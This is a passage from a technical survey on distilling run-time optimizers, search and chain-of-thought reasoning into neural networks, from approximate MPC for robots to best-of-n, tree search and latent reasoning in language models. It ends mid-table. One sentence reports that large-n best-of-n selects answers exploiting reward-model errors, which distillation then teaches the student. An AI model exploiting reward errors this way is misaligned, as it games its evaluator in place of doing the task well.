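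In the supervised step, this cost function affects the network only indirectly, through the controllers' actions, the weights on errors and the multipliers. The deployed network converts sensor readings into rotor speeds. It contains no cost function, and no single number in it represents the safety distance. As with the cart, changing the objective would require new solutions from the teacher and retraining.

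Privileged information makes it harder to restore the evaluator later. The quadrotor's cost function depends on the vehicle's height and exact distance from obstacles, and the PR2's depends on the target object's position. The deployed networks receive none of these quantities directly, so even a robot that carried the original cost function would first need to estimate them from its sensors.

Some of these choices can remain adjustable as inputs to the network. Users of *GCImOpt* can give the network a new goal without retraining it, but changing the penalty on effort requires retraining. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025) keeps the optimizer. Its network receives the start, the goal and the obstacles for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the station, and predicts a trajectory that the optimizer uses as its first guess. The cost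 function still determines the final path.

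## Neural replacements for run-time optimizers

Guided policy search changes the optimizer's solutions to suit the network. Many control engineers take the simpler approach of designing a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step, training a network on its solutions, and replacing the controller with the network. The original controller usually uses model predictive control (MPC), so engineers call the network version approximate MPC.

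### The control loop

An MPC controller estimates the current state, plans a sequence of controls, applies the first one and then plans again. In simplified form, Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writes the problem in each cycle as

minimize Φ(x_N) + Σ ℓ(x_i, u_i) over the controls u_0, …, u_{N−1},

subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every state and control within its limits and x_N in a terminal set.

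f is the model of the system, ℓ is the cost of one step, and N is the horizon, the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The limits may describe a motor's maximum torque or the distance to a wall. The terminal cost Φ stands for everything after the horizon.

Without a terminal cost, a controller can solve every optimization problem exactly and still fail to stabilize the system. Lee gives the example of a system x' = a·x + u with a > 1, which drifts away from zero without control. Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and minimizes (q·x² + r·u²)/2, with no terminal cost on the next state. The optimal control is then always zero, so the controller never corrects the drift. Adding a terminal cost of s·x'²/2 makes the system stable if s > r(a − 1).

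A suitable terminal set ensures that the next problem also has a solution. After applying the first control, the controller can keep the rest of its plan and append one step of a simple backup controller that stays inside the terminal set. The resulting plan satisfies all the constraints. Under further conditions on the terminal cost, the optimal cost falls from step to step and the system settles at its target. Both arguments assume an accurate model and fixed constraints.

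State estimation, optimization and communication must also all finish within one control step, with some time to spare. Lee warns that being fast on average is not enough, because a late solution applies to a state that the robot has already left.

### Fitting a network to the loop

To build an approximate MPC, engineers run the optimizer on many sampled states and record the first control of each plan. They then train a network to map states to these controls, usually by minimizing squared error. The network takes about the same time for every state, while an optimizer may need much longer for some states than for others.

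*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo et al., 2026) uses a neural network to replace an optimizer that swings a pendulum upright in the shortest possible time. The pendulum hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm, and each plan covers 60 steps of 30 milliseconds. The optimizer took 114 milliseconds on average and 733 at worst, so it could reliably run at only 1.36 Hz. Its plan, however, changes the control 33 times a second. The network took at most 10.6 milliseconds on a laptop processor and 1.0 on the laptop's graphics chip, which allows rates of about 95 and 1,000 Hz.

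Slow optimizers also take a long time to label training data. De Baecke and colleagues gave the network a second output that predicts the time left until the pendulum is upright. On an optimal path, this prediction should fall by 30 milliseconds at every step. Where it stalled or jumped, they ran the optimizer to get new labels. This method matched DAgger's performance with less than half the data and about a third of the training time.

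In simulation, the network and the optimizer each succeeded from about 96% of 1,000 random starting states. The network took a median of 1.62 seconds to bring the pendulum upright, compared with 1.35 seconds for the optimizer. On the physical pendulum, the network ran at 250 Hz and closely followed the simulated path, although its motor commands oscillated rapidly near the upright position.

### Speed and performance

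*RoboKit* (Ye, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distilled optimizers for four robot tasks and timed the originals and the distilled versions on an RTX A5000 graphics card. Two of the tasks are forms of retargeting, which translates human movements into movements of a robot hand or body. *GCImOpt* compares its networks with FATROP, a fast trajectory optimizer, on a laptop processor. The GCImOpt rows below show the largest network for each task.

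| Task | Optimizer (ms) | Network (ms) | Performance of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm trajectories (RoboKit) | 150.61 | 0.63 | Success 95.9%, against 96.7% for the optimizer |
| Humanoid retargeting (RoboKit) | 10.86 | 0.72 | Position error 9.9 cm, against 7.2 cm |
| Hand retargeting (RoboKit) | 5.22 | 0.44 | Position error 4.8 mm, against 7.8 mm |
| Grasping (RoboKit) | 14.87 | 1.71 | Success 71.3%, against 31.3% |
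| 3D quadrotor (GCImOpt) | 84.0 | 0.015 | Success 97.8%, cost 60% above optimal |
| Planar quadrotor (GCImOpt) | 32.8 | 0.014 | Success 99.8%, cost 5% above optimal |
| Arm reaching (GCImOpt) | 4.7 | 0.048 | Success 98.7%, cost about optimal |

Success rates can hide a loss of quality. RoboKit's arm network was 239 times faster per frame than the optimizer and succeeded almost as often, but its rotation error was 56% larger and its jerkiness score was more than twice as high.

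The fastest network in GCImOpt, a small quadrotor network, ran 6,279 times faster than the optimizer but reached its goal in only 28% of attempts. Another quadrotor network succeeded 97.8% of the time and was 5,578 times faster than the optimizer, though its flights still used 60% more control effort than necessary. With longer training, this second network's imitation error kept falling, but its success rate rose and then dropped sharply, probably because imitating the optimal controls more closely made it fly more aggressively and lose stability.

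The gain also depends on how slow the optimizer was. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) reports a network that took 5.3 microseconds per step, only 26% less than the 7.2 taken by the optimizer it copied. A network of the same size could instead imitate a more demanding version of the optimizer that is too slow to run in real time. Ye and colleagues didn't distill inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place, because their optimizer already solves it easily.

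### Networks that outperform their optimizers

In two of the RoboKit tasks, the network did better than the optimizer that supplied its training data. For hand retargeting, Ye and colleagues attribute this to local minima, solutions that no small change can improve. The optimizer sometimes gets stuck in one, while a network trained on many similar poses tends to avoid them.

The explanation is different for grasping, where Ye and colleagues tested the optimizer's grasps in a physics simulation and trained the network only on those that held. In a separate comparison, a network trained on the filtered grasps succeeded 57.9% of the time, while one trained on all of them succeeded 23.8% of the time, which is worse than the optimizer. The simulation acted as a second evaluator with information that the optimizer's cost function lacked, so the network learned from a better teacher than the optimizer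 alone.

Ye and colleagues also trained networks directly on the cost function, without using the optimizer's solutions as labels. In another hand-retargeting test, this reduced the position error from 4.7 to 2.7 millimeters. For grasping, direct training alone failed, but imitation followed by direct training raised the success rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

Some of the pendulum network's runs were also faster than the optimizer's, which shows that the "time-optimal" teacher was not always optimal. GCImOpt's arm networks appeared to beat their optimizer too, with costs slightly below the optimum, but only because a run counted as finished within 2 centimeters of the goal, while the optimizer had to reach the goal exactly.

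### Adjusting the controller without retraining

De Baecke and colleagues note that plain approximate MPC must be retrained on a new dataset whenever the cost function or the model changes.

Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, avoid some of this work by training two networks. The first learns the optimal control for a nominal set of parameters θ_nom, such as masses and friction coefficients. The second learns the sensitivities, which describe how the optimal control changes when each parameter changes slightly. Some optimizers can compute these derivatives along with the solution. The deployed controller combines the two outputs:

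u = π(x) + S(x)·(θ − θ_nom).

An engineer enters the actual parameters θ, and the second term corrects the control. The parameters may also include cost weights and constraint limits.

The correction is a linear approximation, so it works only near the nominal values. For the cart with an adjustable penalty on effort, r, a correction learned at r = 1 reduces the excess cost at r = 2 from 3.3% to 0.8%, but at r = 3 it raises the excess from 9% to 12%. Above r = 4.6, the corrected controller pushes the cart away from its target.

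Hose and colleagues tested their controller on two real carts that each had to swing up a pole and balance it. The training data covered 368,000 starting states and took more than 12,000 processor-core hours to compute. Both networks ran in under 2 milliseconds on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. The carts differed greatly from the nominal model and from each other, with effective masses of about 0.87 and 1.0 kilograms, compared with a nominal 0.51.

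The uncorrected network failed to swing up the pole on either cart. The same pair of networks succeeded on both carts when given parameters estimated from each cart's own movements. When the second cart was run with the first cart's parameters, the pole spun indefinitely or the cart went past its limits. Tuning took minutes, while computing new datasets would have taken weeks.

### Tuning by trial

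Setting the parameters by hand becomes difficult when there are many of them. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2025) automates the process with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the parameters affect a reward, uses it to choose promising values for the next trial, and updates the model with the result. The paper's version searches a limited region around the best values found so far.

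They tested the method on a cart with a pole and on the Mini Wheelbot, a robot that balances on a single wheel and turns using the gyroscopic effect of a second wheel. The Wheelbot controller has 11 adjustable parameters, and its dataset took 86,000 core hours to generate. Starting from settings that already worked, the method improved both machines within 20 trials, or 10 to 15 minutes of operation. The cart swung its pole up faster and stayed closer to the center of its rail, and the Wheelbot overshot less when turning.

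The reward in these trials differed from the MPC cost function. For the cart, for example, the reward rose with the share of time the pole stayed upright, fell if the cart strayed from the center, and was zero if the cart failed or hit a limit. Such a rule is hard to write into MPC, so the method let the engineers pursue an objective the original optimizer lacked.

However, they pursued it by adjusting masses, friction coefficients and other physical parameters. The tuned values need not match those of the real machine, and an engineer could not easily predict the effect of each. A different reward would need another series of trials, so the objective can be adjusted but not edited directly.

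Neither pair of hardware experiments used the sensitivities to change a cost weight, so the experiments are better evidence for adapting to a new machine than for changing an objective. Hose and colleagues warn that the correction may be too inaccurate for very different machines or objectives, and that their method assumes constant parameters, although real parts wear out.

The correction also covers only parameters that the engineers chose before computing the dataset. If the original problem had no obstacle, the network has learned no sensitivity to an obstacle's position. Engineers could include an extra cost term with a weight of zero and learn the sensitivity to that weight, but they would have to anticipate the term. The learned sensitivity can also stop applying when a parameter change makes the optimal plan reach a limit that was in the original problem but did not previously constrain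 the plan, because the optimal control may then change at a different rate.

### Goals as inputs

A network that receives its goal as an input can handle larger changes, because it learns from solutions for many different goals. GCImOpt generates these examples with little computation. If an optimal trajectory passes through a point on the way to its goal, the first part of the trajectory also shows how to reach that point. A trajectory with 40 steps yields 820 training examples this way instead of 40.

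This lets an operator edit one part of the objective. The operator can send the quadrotor to a new place, and the effect is easy to predict. But the operator can't command it to pass through that place at speed, because every goal in training was a hover. The operator also can't add a no-fly zone, because the only constraints in training were actuator limits and simple bounds on the state.

### Losing and restoring guarantees

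In *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) review methods of approximating MPC. They point out that a network loses the optimizer's guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction unless engineers design the method to preserve them.

Engineers can test the finished network statistically by simulating n independent runs. The probability that the observed failure rate differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. For ε = 0.01, about 26,500 runs bring this probability below 1%. The result applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as those in the test, and only as far as the simulation matches the real machine.

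A stricter approach is to design the optimizer to tolerate the network's errors. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) treats these errors as a disturbance to the control signal and designs the MPC to remain safe and stable under any disturbance up to a fixed size. A network whose error always stays below that size has the same guarantee and needs no checks during use. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation.

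The parameter-adaptive controller has a similar guarantee. Suppose the MPC tolerates errors up to η, the first network's error is at most e, and the parameters change by δ. The corrected controller is stable if

e + (e_S + L)·δ < η,

where e_S is the largest error in the learned sensitivities and L bounds the error of the straight-line approximation. With η = 0.10, e = 0.04 and e_S + L = 0.3, the parameters may change by up to 0.2. A more accurate network leaves more room for adjustment. The proof also assumes that the change does not alter which constraints the optimal plan runs up against.

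Proving a bound on a network's worst error is difficult. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe methods that compute the worst error exactly for some types of network, but researchers have tested them only on small problems, such as one with eight state variables and a five-step horizon.

Engineers can also check each control before applying it. De Baecke and colleagues added a safety filter that replaces the network's output with the nearest control that keeps the system in a safe set, meaning states from which it can continue to obey its constraints. In Lee's example, a cart moving at 1 meter per second, with maximum braking of 2 meters per second squared, needs 0.25 meters to stop. If the cart is 0.30 meters from its limit and the network's output would hold its speed for the next 0.1 seconds, only 0.20 meters would remain. The filter therefore makes the cart brake at 0.95 meters per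 second squared, the gentlest braking that still lets it stop in time. If the cart had started only 0.15 meters from its limit, even maximum braking would not have stopped it in time.

Engineers can change the constraint in such a filter without retraining the network. If the limit moves closer, they recompute the safe set and the filter intervenes earlier. The network still proposes controls suited to the old limit, so the cart may move less efficiently. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the cart.

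*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) describes a filter that also uses the original cost function. The network proposes a whole sequence of controls, which the system uses only if it satisfies the constraints and has a lower cost than a safe fallback plan. Otherwise, the system uses the fallback. The paper proves that this system satisfies its constraints and converges.

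The deployed system therefore contains an evaluator again, although it compares only two plans. If an engineer changed the cost function, the system might choose the other plan, but the network would still propose plans that suit the old objective.

Engineers can also keep the optimizer and use the network only to supply its starting guess, as on Astrobee. This preserves all of the optimizer's guarantees. In one large example in the review by Gonzalez Arango and colleagues, however, the network's guess only doubled the optimizer's speed compared with starting from scratch. The practical gain may be smaller, because MPC can normally start from its previous solution.

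## Distilling sampling, scoring and search in language models

A language model can write candidate answers, and a reward model, an answer checker or a tree search can select among them. Developers can then train the language model on the selected answers. As in expert iteration, the teacher is often the student with a search added.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent answers from a reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. If we draw one more answer from the reference model, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer scores higher than the new one with probability n/(n + 1).

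Selection also moves the system away from the reference model. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

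With n = 4, the win rate is 80% and the KL divergence is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. The very best answers become four times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely. Raising n to 16 increases the win rate to 94% and the divergence to 1.84 nats, but requires four times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that both formulas are upper bounds. The formulas are accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, as with long texts. They overestimate when a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward favors yes. Best-of-4 then returns yes 15 times out of 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats. This divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats however many samples the system draws, while the formula grows without limit.

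Best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for generation. It also delays the answer, because the evaluator needs complete candidates. A voice assistant has to start speaking before it has finished its answer, so *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) distills best-of-n into the model. The method resamples the assistant's lowest-scoring turns in real conversations and trains the model to prefer the best new candidate over the worst.

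### Matching the best-of-n distribution

The simplest way to distill best-of-n is to fine-tune the model on the winning answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, added a second term to this loss:

(1 − w)·KL(best-of-n ‖ π) + w·KL(π ‖ best-of-n),

where π is the student and w sets the balance. The first term is the loss for fine-tuning on the winners. For the second term, the student writes its own answers and learns by reinforcement which ones best-of-n would favor. On a summarization task with n = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences. Fine-tuning on winners alone improved the reward ranking of the student's answers less.

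Training with a large n takes a lot of compute, but BOND can build n up in rounds. Taking the best of two answers from a best-of-2 system is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 distillation would match best-of-1,024. In practice, the method compares the student with a slowly updated copy of itself and needs only three samples per prompt, one from the student and two from the copy. Google DeepMind trained several of its open Gemma models this way. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND reached higher rewards at the same KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four penalty strengths. But Sessa and colleagues warn that if n is too large, best-of-n eventually selects answers that exploit errors in the reward model, and distillation trains the student to reproduce them.

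One round of distillation can at best match best-of-n applied to the starting model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes keeping best-of-n during use and instead training the model to supply better candidates. The model then learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because choosing among near-copies adds little.

In robotics, a distilled policy can also perform worse than search. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-n selection of robot actions with a one-step policy trained on the same evaluator's gradients. The policy eventually matched best-of-n's 96% success rate on one task. On a harder task, where best-of-n reached 91%, no tested setting of the policy worked. On a set of puzzles, the policy peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-n improved to 40%. Best-of-n chooses only among actions that resemble the training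 data, whereas the one-step policy can learn to produce unfamiliar actions that the evaluator may overrate.

### The reward-tilted target

Many developers skip best-of-n and train on the reward directly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For one prompt, they maximize

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

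π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy tilted toward high rewards. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and probability 0.2, and a wrong one has reward 0 and probability 0.8. With β = 1, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.40, and with β = 0.25 it rises to 0.93.

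Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence, which makes π* the posterior. Computing Z exactly would require summing over every possible text. A direct method could approximate the posterior for one prompt by drawing many answers and resampling them in proportion to exp(r/β). Training instead fits one network to the posteriors for all prompts, so it is amortized inference in the sense used for variational autoencoders, with the prompt in place of the image and the answer in place of the code. Korbak and Perez also show that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers and loses the variety of the original model.

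Best-of-n has nearly the same form. Sessa and colleagues show that when repeated answers are rare, its distribution is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp((n − 1)·log u(y)).

This is a tilted policy with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), or one third for n = 4. Only the ranking of answers matters, so doubling every score doesn't change the policy. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad answers more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the top.

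### Filtered self-training

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can check the result, so no reward model is needed. In filtered self-training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, is fine-tuned on those with the correct final answer, and repeats the process. This is expert iteration with sampling as the search and the answer checker as the evaluator. The target is the reference policy restricted to correct solutions, a tilted policy with a reward of minus infinity for wrong answers.

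STaR (2022) adds a way to learn from failures. When the model gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and generates reasoning that leads to it. The model is then trained on that reasoning without the hint. ReST-EM (2023) describes the loop as expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it.

Without hints, the model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including a correct solution. The checker also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

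Tree search can make correct solutions easier to find. In *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 15,000 questions with final answers but no worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they built ten search trees per question and trained the model on up to four correct solutions to each. They also trained a value head on both correct and incorrect solutions so that it could score partial solutions.

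On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the starting model solved 33.2% when given two worked examples in its prompt. After training, the model solved 53.6% by writing a single solution, in 1.6 seconds on average. Tree search guided by the value head raised the score to 64.0% but took 10.1 seconds, so three rounds of distillation still left single solutions more than 10 points behind tree search. A faster search, which kept the three most promising partial solutions at each step, solved 66.3% in 2.3 seconds. In use, the system had to rely on its value head, without the known answers that the checker could compare against during training.

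If no correct answers are available, a majority vote can select the training targets. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a student can learn at the same rate as a group of models by training on the group's majority answers to additional unlabeled prompts.

### Distilling prompts and pipelines

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had received instructions, examples or other text that it no longer sees. The teacher receives a context c along with the question x, while the student receives only x. Training minimizes

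KL(π_teacher(· | c, x) ‖ π_student(· | x)).

The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student. If c is a fixed set of instructions, the student can learn its effects and does not have to process it each time. But if c contains facts that change with every question, the student cannot infer them, as with privileged information in robotics.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to pipelines that produce intermediate text before the answer. They ran each pipeline on unlabeled questions, discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to give the final answer directly. To filter out unreliable answers, they sampled the pipeline several times and took the majority answer, or checked that its choice stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options.

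"Distilling System 2 into System 1" tested four techniques. Rephrase and Respond restates the question before answering. System 2 Attention removes biased or irrelevant material from the question. Branch-Solve-Merge grades two competing responses on several criteria and combines the scores. Chain of thought writes out the reasoning step by step.

| Technique and task | Direct answer | Full pipeline | Distilled | Tokens, pipeline → distilled |
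|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond: joining last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond: tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| System 2 Attention: trivia with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge: agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Chain of thought: grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

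The student outperformed its teacher on three of these tasks, but it had also been trained on that type of question, and the filter had removed many of the teacher's mistakes. On the last-letter task, training on the model's own filtered direct answers raised accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%. Training on the pipeline's unfiltered answers gave 87.5%. Training on the question type, better answers and filtering therefore all contributed to the 98.0%.

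Chain of thought did not distill. Errors in the training answers can't explain this, because 56.8% of the answers were correct and a student that had learned to match them would have scored far above 7.1%. The successful pipelines mostly clarify a question or combine several judgments, while mathematics problems require a series of calculations, each depending on the last. Yu and colleagues removed all the written steps at once, whereas other methods remove them gradually.

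An explicit planner can be easier to distill. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses questions and updates its beliefs from the answers. Training raised the success rate within 18 questions on a circuit-decoding task from 0% to 92.7%, compared with 100% for the teacher program. In a word-guessing game, it cut the average number of attempts from 32.0 to 3.4, compared with the teacher's average of 2.3.

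### Turning game search into text

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can learn general reasoning from board-game searches. They trained programs related to MuZero to play four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. At selected positions, the program for that game ran 50 simulations and recorded its preferred move, the alternatives and their likely consequences. The researchers replayed these sequences of moves under the rules of the game and converted them into short written explanations. The final dataset had about 15,600 examples, a fifth of which were simpler questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

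They compared two ways of training on this text. Plain imitation fine-tunes the student on the explanations. In self-distillation, the student writes its own response, and a frozen copy of the same model, given the explanation, supplies target probabilities for each token. This is context distillation on the student's own text, and it addresses the mismatch DAgger was designed to correct.

A control condition used the same self-distillation method but took its moves and explanations from a simple rule-based player that did no search. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, then the win rate on games not used in training.

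| Model | Before training | Search, plain imitation | Rule-based player, self-distillation | Search, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 15% | 30.3 / 20% | 33.9 / 35% | 36.6 / 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 / 45% | 46.8 / 55% | 51.0 / 45% | 51.4 / 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 / 54% | 75.4 / 16% | 74.9 / 56% | 75.0 / 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 45% | 20.2 / 45% | 19.3 / 50% | 19.2 / 50% |

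The smallest model gained 12.5 points in mathematics when trained on data from search, and 9.8 points when trained on data from the rule-based player, which was the control. Search therefore added at most 2.7 points, and on the other three models its scores were within half a point of the control. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from something the two datasets shared, such as practice at giving answers in the required format. Search had a clearer effect on game play, where it beat the control on three of the four models.

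Training on a wider variety of rules helped about as much as using search. When Molfetta and colleagues trained the smallest model on a different set of games with many rule variants, its average mathematics score reached 39.2. Plain imitation also caused the larger Qwen model to make illegal moves. With thinking on, it had made legal moves in every test, but after this training it did so only 31% of the time.

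### Tree search and simpler reinforcement learning

Tree search at inference time often improves a language model's answers. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check results, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports typical gains of 10% to 40% over writing a single answer.

The advantage over a model trained by reinforcement learning is much smaller. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several complete answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. GRPO already uses both sampling and a checker, so a tree must add something beyond them. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which tree-based training performed about as well as GRPO-style methods or only modestly better. It also notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025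 reasoning model, reported difficulty using MCTS to improve their model repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how MCTS counts visits. Two branches from a position in a language model's search tree may be the same argument in different words, whereas in Go they represent different moves. The search gives each wording its own exploration bonus, so it keeps returning to ideas it has already tried. In a simplified model where every inferior idea has m equivalent wordings, the long-run overhead of exploration is m times what it would be if those wordings shared a visit count.

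Their solution estimates how familiar a branch is from the language model's internal activations, so that similar arguments share a count. Using it in both training and testing raised average mathematics accuracy over standard MCTS by 5.0 points on one model and 4.4 on another. This supports their diagnosis but does not by itself show that tree search is worth the computation it requires compared with GRPO.

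Branching can also help without a search for high rewards. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter student write a solution, then restarted it from up to three points where it was uncertain or disagreed with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher scored every token on every branch, so the method needed no answer checker. The student averaged 44.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.1% when it wrote seven independent solutions per problem and received the same kind of feedback. GRPO reached 35.6%, but it had no teacher and learned only from whether answers were correct.

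## Training chain of thought into weights

Chain of thought, like search, is computation done when the model is used. A language model runs once for every token it writes, and each new token can build on the earlier ones. Training can move some of this computation into the weights, so that the model answers with little or no written reasoning. Yu and colleagues tried and failed to remove all the written steps at once for grade-school mathematics, but other methods remove them gradually or replace them with vectors.

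### What counts as internalization

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways for a model to get from a question x to an answer y. For 12 × 3, the intermediate steps z might be 6 + 30.

- **No chain of thought.** The model trains on questions and answers alone and learns P(y|x).
- **Explicit chain of thought.** The model learns P(z|x)·P(y|x,z), so it writes "6 + 30" and then 36.
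- **Implicit chain of thought.** The model trains with the steps but writes only 36 in use.

Internalization in the strict sense means implicit chain of thought. In use, a model trained this way produces the same kind of output as one that never saw the reasoning steps, and the two differ only in their training.

Two other approaches save tokens. One trains a model to reason briefly, so it still writes out its reasoning but in fewer words. The other has the model reason in continuous vectors instead of words, but it still runs several extra times before answering, and each run builds on the last. Researchers often call the second approach implicit chain of thought too, so it helps to check what a model produces between the question and the answer.

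### Matching hidden states and deleting tokens

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use. In 2023, Deng and colleagues started with a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. They took one hidden state from each layer, moving from the lowest layer at the start of the reasoning to the highest layer near its end. They trained a student model to answer from these states and a second network, the emulator, to predict the states from the question alone. They then trained the student and emulator together.

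The emulator had the same averaging problem as the robot driving around a post. To add 30 books and 25 books, a teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, which produce different hidden states. With squared error, the best prediction is their average, which matches neither. The emulator was therefore made to predict which token the teacher would write, then the state that goes with it. With this method, GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, solved 96% of five-digit multiplications, compared with 2% when trained on answers alone. It solved only 22% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems.

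Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this system with a simpler one, stepwise internalization. The model first learns to write all m reasoning tokens and the answer. Training then deletes tokens from the beginning of the reasoning, using the loss

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x),

where s is the number of tokens deleted so far. For 12 × 34, the full reasoning is 48 + 360. The researchers write the digits in reverse, so the model first learns to produce "8 4 + 0 6 3" before the answer "8 0 4". It next learns to start from "4 + 0 6 3", then from "+ 0 6 3", until only the answer is left.

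Each deletion changes the training problem abruptly. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics each time, and in about 2% of cases they deleted extra tokens early to give the model practice with the next stage. Deleting from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than deleting from the start. They suspect that the model can spread early steps over its processing of the whole question but has only a few positions in which to carry out late ones.

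GPT-2 Small reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit multiplication after training that gradually deleted its written reasoning, and it ran 11 times faster than when it wrote the reasoning out. When trained without the written steps, it solved none of these problems. The reasoning was 246 tokens long, so deleting eight tokens per pass through the data took about 31 passes. Deleting 16 per pass made training fail on seven-digit problems. Even at eight tokens per pass, one nine-digit run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random seed.

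The 2024 results on GSM8K were less impressive. Mistral 7B solved 51% after internalization, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written reasoning. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 31%, 28% and 74%, so internalization recovered almost none of the benefit of written reasoning.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A language model normally converts its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks one token and feeds it back in. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, which skips picking a token and feeds the hidden state back as the next input. Training replaces the written reasoning steps with these "continuous thoughts" in stages. Because the model doesn't pick tokens between thoughts, the training signal from the answer can pass back through every thought.

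*CODI* (2025) describes a method without this gradual replacement. One network practices both explicit reasoning, as the teacher, and continuous reasoning, as the student. The loss is

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD,

where L_KD penalizes differences between the two hidden states at a single token just before the answer. The student can reach that state by any route.

Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *LoRi*, argue that one token carries too little information about a long calculation. They found that the teacher's hidden states during reasoning vary mostly along a small number of directions. LoRi projects the states of both teacher and student onto these directions and matches summary statistics:

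L_rationale = ω_C·‖C_S − C_T‖² + ω_μ·‖μ_S − μ_T‖².

μ is the average state over all reasoning steps, C describes how the components vary together, and the weights ω balance the two terms. Both statistics are averages, so they can be compared across sequences of different lengths, such as five vectors and hundreds of written tokens. Another term matches the states just before the answer, as in CODI.

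The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, a more difficult version, as Solgi and colleagues report it.

| Method | Llama 1B: GSM8K / Hard | Llama 8B: GSM8K / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 30.9% / 7.1% | 39.5% / 9.8% |
| Coconut | 45.3% / 9.9% | – |
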